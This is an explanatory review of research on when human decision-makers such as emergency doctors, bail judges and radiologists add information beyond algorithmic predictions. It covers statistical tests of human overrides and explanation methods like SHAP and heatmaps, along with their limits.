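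*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to fairness between two groups. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong predictions and fairness by how similar the groups' shares of "yes" decisions are. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no model among the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If none would, the method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. The result is mathematical so far, and they are still preparing software and applications to real data.

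### Heart attack tests at one hospital

When a doctor doesn't test a patient for a heart attack, there is no test result to check the decision against, but a missed heart attack usually has consequences within weeks. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses those consequences to judge doctors' decisions. The 2023 revision covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. It excludes patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, for whom invasive treatment would often make little sense.

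Doctors tested for a blockage after 2.9% of the visits, using either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the heart's arteries and X-rays them. Of the tested patients, 14.6% went on to have bypass surgery or a stent, a tube that holds the artery open. The study counts those tests as positive.

The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would be positive. It used 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, including past diagnoses, two years of laboratory results and the main symptom. They trained it on three-quarters of the patients and based nearly all of their findings on the rest.

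The model's only job was to find groups of patients about whom doctors might be wrong. What happened to those patients then decided the matter. A poor model might fail to find any mistakes, but it could not make a useful test look wasteful. Testing a group is wasteful if

share of tests that are positive < cost of a test ÷ (benefit of treatment − cost of treatment),

with everything on the right measured in the same units, such as dollars. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column covers all patients in the same range of risk, tested or not.

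| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second fifth | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Middle fifth | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

On average, the tests cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, well within the common limit of $150,000, but 62% of them exceeded that limit. Selective labels don't affect this finding, because all these patients had the test. Doctors' private information doesn't justify testing the patients whom the model rated low risk either. If the doctors had seen something alarming in those patients, more of the tests would have been positive.

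The dollar amounts are less certain, because the lowest fifth contains only about 360 tests and four positive results, and because the costs depend on how much treatment helps. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried a range of plausible treatment effects, the cost in each of the three lowest fifths stayed above $150,000.

### The high-risk patients whom nobody tested

Doctors left about 62% of the patients in the highest range of risk untested, but that alone doesn't show they were wrong. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECGs, which the doctors had seen and used well, for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including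 all of the highest-risk untested ones.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late diagnoses of a blockage or heart damage confirmed by a blood test. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all the untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would not have been justified. But the rate was 8.3% in the two highest of ten risk groups and 15.6% in the highest, although that group contained only about 90 visits.

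If the doctors had skipped these tests because they knew the patients were safe, few of the patients would have come to harm. But the doctors might have known that some patients were at risk but too frail for surgery. To check this, the researchers looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors give to practically anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, even if invasive treatment is out of the question. In the highest-risk quarter, these patients had an event rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.5% for all untested patients. The lower rate suggests that doctors did know something that wasn't in the records, but they seem to have overlooked the danger to many of the others.

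Adverse events still don't prove that a test would have helped, since some of the deaths may have had nothing to do with a blocked artery. For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during different shifts at the triage desk, where staff first see patients. Some shifts led to more testing than others, and a patient's shift depended on when they happened to arrive. For each patient, the researchers measured the shift's testing rate from its other patients, and adjusted for predicted risk, the hour, the day and the time of year.

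Averaged over all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among the highest-risk patients, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing. That is about a third of the group's 7.7% death rate. Lower-risk patients did not benefit, which suggests that the difference was not simply due to better all-round care on high-testing shifts. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were also similar in age, sex, income and heart disease risk factors.

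The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. For the highest-risk patients, the widest gap in testing the study reports is between 5.8% on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing ones, or about 27 extra tests per 100 patients. If those 27 tests prevented 2.5 deaths, that is more than nine deaths prevented per 100 tests, in a group where fewer than eight in 100 die within a year. The extra tests would have to reach patients who were much sicker than the rest of the group. It seems more likely that the estimate is too high, or that high-testing shifts also helped these patients in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the link between predicted risk and benefit runs from almost zero to nearly twice the reported value.

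The direction of the finding is therefore more certain than its size. Estimates of how many tests were missing vary just as widely. In the 2023 version, they range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors already perform, depending on which patients are assumed to benefit. In a 2021 revision, Mullainathan and Obermeyer put the figure at 61%. They also found both kinds of error in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States, but those data lacked ECGs and arrival times, so they could not repeat their strongest checks.

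### Why the doctors were wrong

Payment for each test could explain why doctors order too many, but not why they also leave high-risk patients untested. Making both mistakes suggests that doctors misjudge risk. Telling them to test less could therefore do harm, because doctors on low-testing shifts test fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, and the testing rate for the highest-risk patients was lower by a similar proportion.

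To study the errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of linear models of heart attack risk, each using more facts than the last. The model that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 facts, while the one that best predicted positive tests used 224. The extra risk information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive but had no detectable relation to whom the doctors tested. The doctors seem to have weighed the 49 facts fairly well but neglected many others that have little effect individually and add up to a good deal. Earlier psychologists, including Meehl, had suggested that people's rules are too complicated, not too simple.

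Doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. The pattern extended to a group of nine symptoms that are more common in people with a blockage, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors tested patients whose risk looked highest on these symptoms alone as if their risk had risen from the middle of the distribution to its top 2%. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

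A doctor might object that "chest pain" in a database doesn't show whether the pain is crushing or mild. If such details had justified the extra tests, symptoms should have helped predict positive results beyond the full model's own predictions, and they did not. But that check covers only patients who were tested, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on psychology suggestive. Experience may help, since doctors who had practised longer ordered fewer tests overall and matched them more closely to risk.

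### When there is no clean outcome

Even a heart attack can be hard to define in data. In their slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask which variable an AI system should predict. One candidate is troponin, a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle dies, and another is a particular change on the ECG. Troponin can rise after damage from causes other than a blockage, so a doctor who correctly rules out a blockage may look wrong if the analyst uses troponin as the outcome.

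Drug trials often have a panel of doctors review each patient's file against a written definition, without knowing who received the drug. The same approach can settle disagreements between a human and a model, as long as the panel sees neither one's answer. Panellists should not know how the case ended either, or they may find warning signs that nobody could have recognised at the time.

A panel can still be wrong, which limits what it can measure. Suppose three experts each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with the majority in 0.95 × 0.896 + 0.05 × 0.104 = 85.6% of cases. A doctor who always gives the majority's answer will appear far better than the model, despite being right only 89.6% of the time. This is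 a real risk because doctors and panellists often share the same training. Keeping each expert's answer, rather than only the majority's, at least shows which cases the panel found doubtful, and later evidence such as a biopsy or an autopsy can check some of the rest.

Most studies use whatever outcomes the records contain, so it matters which side a flawed label favours. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if a stent or surgery followed. Some of those treatments may have been unnecessary, but counting them would make testing look more useful than it was, so this flaw can't explain their finding that many tests were wasted. They also missed any non-fatal event that took a patient to a different hospital system, which makes the untested patients look safer than they were. Arrest records can be as one-sided as the health care costs that the commercial program used as a measure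 of illness. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, defendants from that neighbourhood may be arrested more often after release even if they behave the same way as defendants from the other, and the judges who released them will then look mistaken more often.

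## Testing whether human overrides add information

Outcomes can show that a particular override was right, but a doctor who overrides a model at random will also be right some of the time. A hospital or court needs to know whether people's overrides contain information the model lacks before deciding how freely to allow them.

### What an override can contain

Suppose a model recommends detaining a defendant and the judge releases her. The judge may have private information, such as that the defendant's sister has promised to drive her to court. Or the judge may accept the model's risk estimate but have a different goal, such as detaining fewer people. The override may also come from bias, such as a habit of underestimating the risk of everyone with a clean record. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) uses the term "systematic prediction mistake" for decisions based on wrong estimates of risk for groups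 of defendants, given their recorded characteristics. Other overrides are noise. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by a university football team.

The court's response should depend on why judges override the model. If they have information the model lacks, the court should keep allowing overrides or start recording that information. If they only want to detain fewer people, the court can debate the threshold for detention openly. It should discourage overrides that come from bias or noise. A judge may also outperform a crude model by weighing the recorded facts more sensibly, and a better model could do the same.

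### A less accurate person can still help

In an invented example, a model uses the records of 200 patients to classify 100 as high risk, of whom 80 are ill, and 100 as low risk, of whom 10 are ill. The doctor reads the records badly but also examines the patients.

| Model's answer | Doctor says "ill" | Doctor says "healthy" | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" (100 patients) | 80 patients, 75 of them ill | 20 patients, 5 of them ill | 80 | 90 |
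| "Healthy" (100 patients) | 48 patients, 8 of them ill | 52 patients, 2 of them ill | 90 | 58 |

The model is right about 170 patients (85%) and the doctor about 148 (74%). Following the doctor in the first row and the model in the second gives 180 correct answers (90%), so the doctor's judgement improves on the model alone even though the doctor is less accurate overall.

The doctor's answer adds information in the second row too. Of the patients the doctor calls ill, 17% are ill, compared with 4% of those the doctor calls healthy. Both figures are far below 50%, so the doctor's answer doesn't change the best guess, which is "healthy" for everyone in the row. But if a follow-up test is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 10%, the doctor's answer should determine who gets it.

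Alur and colleagues give a more general version. Let the outcome be Y = X + U + noise, where X is in the records and only the expert sees U. The best a model can do is predict X. The expert notices only whether each quantity is positive or negative, and predicts sign(X) + sign(U) + noise. This prediction can be much less accurate than the model's and still contain information about U. An expert who ignores U and predicts sign(X) + noise adds no information. Both experts can be less accurate than the model, so comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't show which one adds information.

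### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how judges' overrides affected the accuracy of bail decisions. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

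The report also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone. The judges generally based their decisions on this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges knew, which is rare in studies of private information.

To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The comparison is

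misconduct rate among the 80 the judge released − misconduct rate among the 80 with the lowest scores,

where misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. If the judge is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order, the two sets of 80 are identical and the difference is zero. A positive difference means that the judge's ranking is worse than the algorithm's, and a negative one that it is better.

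Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores will have stayed in jail, so their outcomes are missing, a problem called selective labels. Judges working the same kind of shift received similar defendants, so the researchers could extend a straight-line trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. They did this separately for the defendants at or below each score, which gave the misconduct rate among those the algorithm would release, at every release rate the judges used. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

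About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Random release would have produced the population's average misconduct rate of 14.7%, but the rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust than the comparison with random release. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 92% did worse than random release. When they counted only missed court dates as misconduct, 76% did worse than the algorithm and 20% did worse than random release. The method also depends heavily on extending the trend across judges. Without any assumption about what jailed defendants would have done if released,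 the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but this figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Differences between judges do seem to last. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge who was one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

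### What set the better judges apart

Because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. The high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points higher. Some of this gap is probably luck, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare their misconduct rates.

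The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race and party made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but this could be luck, since testing eight characteristics gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant when none matters.

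To test whether private information explained the difference, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. They then estimated the results if the judges had always followed their predicted decisions. These results were nearly identical for the two groups, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the other judges' were worse. So when judges departed from their predicted decisions, the high-skill group seem to have used useful information, while the rest mostly added noise.

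Some of that noise is visible in the data. An out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9 percentage points among low-skill judges and 3 points among high-skill ones, although it barely predicted misconduct. After low-skill judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change (p = 0.064 for the difference between the groups). Across all judges, the release rate after such a case fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white ones, so this reaction was biased as well as noisy.

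In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. They were also more likely to release people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these conditions may explain the high-skill judges' lower misconduct rates, even if those judges were no better at predicting who was dangerous. The comparison with the algorithm can't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of better prediction.

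### Is misconduct all that judges should care about?

A judge who deliberately accepts more risk from some defendants than from others can look unskilled in this comparison. For example, releasing a riskier defendant so that her children don't go into care would count against a judge who had estimated every risk correctly.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so they should not be pursuing other aims. The researchers still checked several other explanations for why judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, but 94% did worse than the algorithm when only violent offences counted, and 91% did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. The low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness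 either, since judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

These checks don't cover family responsibilities or jobs, so some judges may have had humane reasons for decisions that look like errors. Someone who thinks the law is too narrow could defend those decisions, but it is harder to defend detaining more people for a few shifts after an unrelated violent arrest. The method also doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment as well as risk.

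### Swapping the predictions of identical cases

Angelova and colleagues measured whether overrides improved decisions. Alur and colleagues test for something weaker: whether human predictions contain any information about the outcome beyond the recorded facts. Their test starts from the assumption that they don't, written as

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the human's prediction and X the recorded facts. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so among cases with the same recorded facts, the prediction would be unrelated to the outcome. The test then looks for evidence against this:

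1. Pair cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the human's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two human predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these rounds that had fewer errors than the original data, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

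Suppose two patients have identical records. The doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, the opposite choice was just as likely. One such pair could easily be luck, but 40 of them, with hardly any in which only the patient sent home needed treatment, would be strong evidence that the doctor was using information missing from the records.

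Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level. The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. By that standard, the doctors were right for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and would have missed almost no one who needed care.

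Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). Swapping doesn't change how many patients are admitted, so the doctors' general caution can't explain the result. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

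Another possible explanation is that the score puts haemoglobin into broad bands, while a doctor can see the exact value. Patients whom the score treats as identical may therefore have had different laboratory results, which a model could also use. Alur and colleagues report similar findings with other definitions of the recorded facts, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

The other problem is that admission may affect the outcome. In each of the 42 pairs, the admitted patient had an adverse outcome and the patient sent home did not. But a patient at home can't have an urgent procedure without coming back. If a patient's bleeding stopped by itself at home, the discharge would appear correct in the data, even if a specialist would have operated on that patient in hospital. The study reduces this problem because emergency doctors decided on admission, specialists usually decided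 on procedures, and readmissions counted as adverse outcomes. But the problem remains, because the test assumes that predictions have no effect on outcomes.

Pairs that match only roughly can also produce a false pass, because the doctor may be responding to a recorded difference between the patients. Alur and colleagues prove that, with L pairs, imperfect matching adds at most

1 − (1 − ε)^L

to the chance of a false pass. Here ε is the furthest that any pair departs from a 50:50 chance of the two predictions being the other way round. With 100 pairs and an ε of just 0.01, the limit is 63%, which is no protection at all. The 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients matched exactly, so their result needs no such allowance.

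### Groups that no model can tell apart

Exact matches become rarer as records get longer. With only nine facts per patient, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most with just a handful of people, and no two X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore group cases that a chosen class of models can't tell apart, instead of requiring exact matches (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*). The class might be eight existing image classifiers, or every decision tree with up to three levels.

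A group of cases is *indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where α is a small number. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when higher predictions tend to go with higher outcomes and zero when there is no such tendency. So within the group, no model's predictions have more than a weak relation to what happened. The method divides all the cases into groups of this kind, known as a *multicalibrated partition*, and then checks whether human predictions are still related to outcomes inside each group.

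With a few existing models, an analyst can group cases that receive similar predictions from all of them. If the class of models is infinite, as with decision trees, an algorithm builds one predictor in stages. At each stage, it searches for a tree that would improve the predictor among cases with similar predicted risk, and adds the improvement. It stops when no tree helps much. Cases with similar final predictions then form a group.

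Alur and colleagues also prove how much the human's predictions can help. Adjust them by fitting a straight line to the outcomes in each group. Then, for any model in the class,

error using the human + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of the model + 2α,

where error means the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For instance, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model can tell which. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.25. A doctor correctly classifies 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. Predicting 70% for those the doctor calls ill and 30% for the others gives an error of 0.21. The covariance is 0.10, and 4 × 0.10² is exactly the improvement of 0.04.

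The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, three radiologists and the eight models performed about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), every model predicted atelectasis, and the radiologists' answers still helped to separate patients with the condition from those without it. In this group, the first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the patients who had atelectasis and 42.9% of those who did not.

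It is easy to read too much into this result. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The models predicted a collapsed lung for every patient, so they were right 106 times. The first radiologist was right 107 times, correctly ruling out a collapsed lung in 18 patients but missing it in 17. A "no" from this radiologist lowered the probability of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%. That is useful information, but a hospital that follows up every patient with a risk above 30% would still follow up the patients this radiologist cleared.

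The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patient. They may have read these images better than the models did. But the correct answer was defined as the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistakes they shared with that panel counted as correct. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of experiments comparing versions of web pages. The experts agreed with one another far more than they would by chance, yet their individual predictions were right 48.5% of the time and their majority was right in 24 of 50 cases.

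The bleeding patients' outcomes don't depend on a vote. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used the method to sort these patients into seven groups that trees of up to three levels could not usefully divide further. Among 724 patients held back for testing, doctors' decisions were still somewhat related to outcomes within these groups. However, adding the decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not significant. The researchers compared the separate confidence intervals of the two errors, but comparing the errors patient by patient might have been more sensitive.

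A task with photographs is a clearer example of people adding information despite being less accurate than a model. Participants looked at photos of teams that had tried an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed which teams had succeeded. A model based on 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of participants was right 67.3% of the time. Yet within each of the three groups into which the model sorted the test photos, people's guesses were related to the result. They could see the whole photo, including details not captured by the model's 33 features.

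### What a pass or a failure permits

When people pass one of these tests, the next step is to find out what they know. Their advantage may be temporary. If the bleeding patients' doctors were asking about blood thinners, a nurse could record the answer and the next model could use it. If people passed a test against short decision trees, a larger model might still find the same pattern in the existing data.

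A pass also doesn't mean that people should be free to override the model whenever they like. The doctor in the invented example would pass, but would make 22 more mistakes than the model if always given the final decision. And when a group passes, that doesn't mean each member adds information. The hospital test pooled the decisions of many doctors, so a few well-informed ones could have produced the result while the others added nothing. The average for the bail judges similarly hid large differences between them.

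A failure may only mean that there were too few cases. Of the 1,000 pairs of identical bleeding patients, 956 were uninformative because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors treated them alike. Suppose a hospital has 20 informative pairs, and its doctors know enough to get each one the right way round 70% of the time. A standard test at the 5% level requires them to get 15 of the 20 right, which they would do only 42% of the time. At the rate in the bleeding data, finding 20 informative pairs would take about 900 patients. With 100 pairs, Alur and colleagues found five that favoured the doctors and one against them, which gave a p-value of 0.061.

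Useful and harmful judgements can also cancel out in the total, so the pair test may miss a group of patients for whom following the doctors would help. Even if the doctors convincingly fail the test, the result is only about prediction. Alur and colleagues warn against treating it as a recommendation to automate, because there may be other reasons to want a person to decide, such as accountability.

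Recording errors can make human overrides look more or less informed than they are. If a clerk types in the wrong blood pressure, two different patients may look identical in the database. A doctor who saw the correct reading will then seem to have private information, even though the hospital measured it and a model could have used it. Random errors in the outcomes tend to hide real knowledge, because they mark some correct predictions as wrong. Some of these errors are easy to find by looking for impossible records. In the bail data, 1.4% of the defendants listed as detained were also listed as having committed misconduct on release, probably because of miscoding. Angelova and colleagues confirmed that leaving them out did not change their results.

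## Explaining a single disagreement

A hospital can test whether thousands of past overrides carried information, but a doctor seeing one patient has only a single disagreement to examine. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 34% and her own estimate is about 10%. Most models are too complicated for her to read in full, as she could a short decision tree, so many systems explain the single prediction instead. The explanation might draw her attention to something she missed, or show her that the model has made a mistake.

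### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, starts from the model's average prediction and gives each fact about the patient a share of the difference. Suppose an invented model uses only two facts. Its average prediction is 10% for all patients, 16% for those over 70, 20% for those with a previous heart attack, and 34% for those with both. The doctor's patient has both, so there are 24 percentage points to share out. The effect of each fact depends on which one the model learns first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

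| Order | Points added by age | Points added by the previous heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Heart attack first | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| SHAP value (average) | 10 | 14 |

For a model with m features, the SHAP value of feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of

[ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ g(S and i) − g(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and g(S) is the model's average prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

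The 14 points are the amount by which the previous heart attack raised the model's prediction for this patient. They don't show that it should have raised the prediction by that much, or whether the doctor has already taken the heart attack into account.

For an X-ray or a scan, the explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image. One common type measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that such maps show which areas of the image influenced the prediction, but not which features in those areas did. A bright patch over the left lung could mean that the model responded to fluid, an old scar or a flaw in the image.

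### What the human has not yet used

A doctor who disagrees with a model mainly needs to know what the prediction adds to her own judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker, who knows how judgements and outcomes have gone together in the past and always makes the best choice on that basis. The calculation has four steps:

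1. Choose a payoff, such as one point for each correct answer.
2. Use past cases to find the ideal decision-maker's average payoff when the human's decision is the only information.
3. Find the average payoff when the model's prediction is available too.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is the value of the prediction to someone who already has the human's decision. It is an upper limit, because people don't use information perfectly.

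Take the invented doctor who examined 200 patients and was right about 148 of them. An ideal decision-maker who sees only the doctor's answers can get at most 148 right. Seeing the model's answers as well raises that to 180, so the model adds 32 correct answers. The model alone is right about 170 patients, so the doctor adds 10.

The same calculation works for a particular prediction. Among the 100 patients whom the model classified as healthy, using the doctor's answers alone gives 58 correct decisions, and using the model's as well gives 90. Among the 100 whom it classified as ill, following the doctor is best whether or not the model's answer is available, so the model doesn't improve the decisions.

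ILIV-SHAP divides this value among the features. (ILIV stands for "instance-level agent-complementary information value".) Like SHAP, it adds the features one at a time and averages over the possible orders. At each step it works out the prediction the model would make from the features added so far, and how much that prediction would help an ideal decision-maker who already has the human's decision. In the formula, the second bracket becomes

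value of g(S and i) − value of g(S).

A feature can therefore have a large SHAP value and an ILIV-SHAP value near zero, if people already make good use of it.

People leave useful information unused even when they can see a model's prediction. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven visual cues, a flickering face could have improved people's judgements the most and the model's predictions the least. Seeing the model's prediction helped people only a little with this cue. In the 2025 analysis of the same experiment, Guo and colleagues estimated that the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

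### A test with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP on 421 online participants, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house. Two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so people could make little sense of them. One model used all six features and the other used only the other four. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

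Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the features where ILIV-SHAP was high. The table shows how many percentage points their average error fell between the first guess and the revised one.

| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Model with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

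Ordinary SHAP made no difference with either model. The highlights helped by about one point when the model had information that people lacked, and did harm when it had less to add. The highlights' gain over SHAP was significant (p = 0.002), but the test treated each person's 12 guesses as independent evidence, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Averaged over the three displays, the six-feature model was not significantly more helpful than the other model (p = 0.555).

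The experiment is a proof of concept, because the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. A participant who saw "Feature Y" highlighted learned that there was a reason to move towards the model's price, but learned nothing about the house. A doctor could look up a highlighted laboratory result and think about it, so the method might be more useful in a hospital, but nobody has tested that. The highlights also cover only what the model can add, so a doctor would not learn from them that her own private information was a good reason to ignore the prediction.

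The overall measure can be used to estimate both what a model adds to human judgement and what human judgement adds to a model. Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with five models that predicted heart problems, using blood tests as the outcome. Every model contained at least 20% of the available information value that the reports had left unused, and the reports added information to every model. The analysis reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so it may understate what the radiologists knew.

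### Can people spot a model's mistakes?

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases, and 226 clinicians, chosen at random, saw heatmaps with the model's predictions, while the other 231 saw no heatmaps.

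Without a model's help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also trained some models to be badly biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. According to Healthcare Dive, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

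Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the heatmaps or not, so the experiment is good evidence of the heatmaps' effect. The bias was more obvious than most real flaws, and clinicians would probably find a subtle flaw even harder to spot. But the clinicians were reading case descriptions, not treating patients, and the experiment tested only one form of explanation. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit.

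Explanations in words can have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they improved results without making people detectably better at recognising bad advice. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

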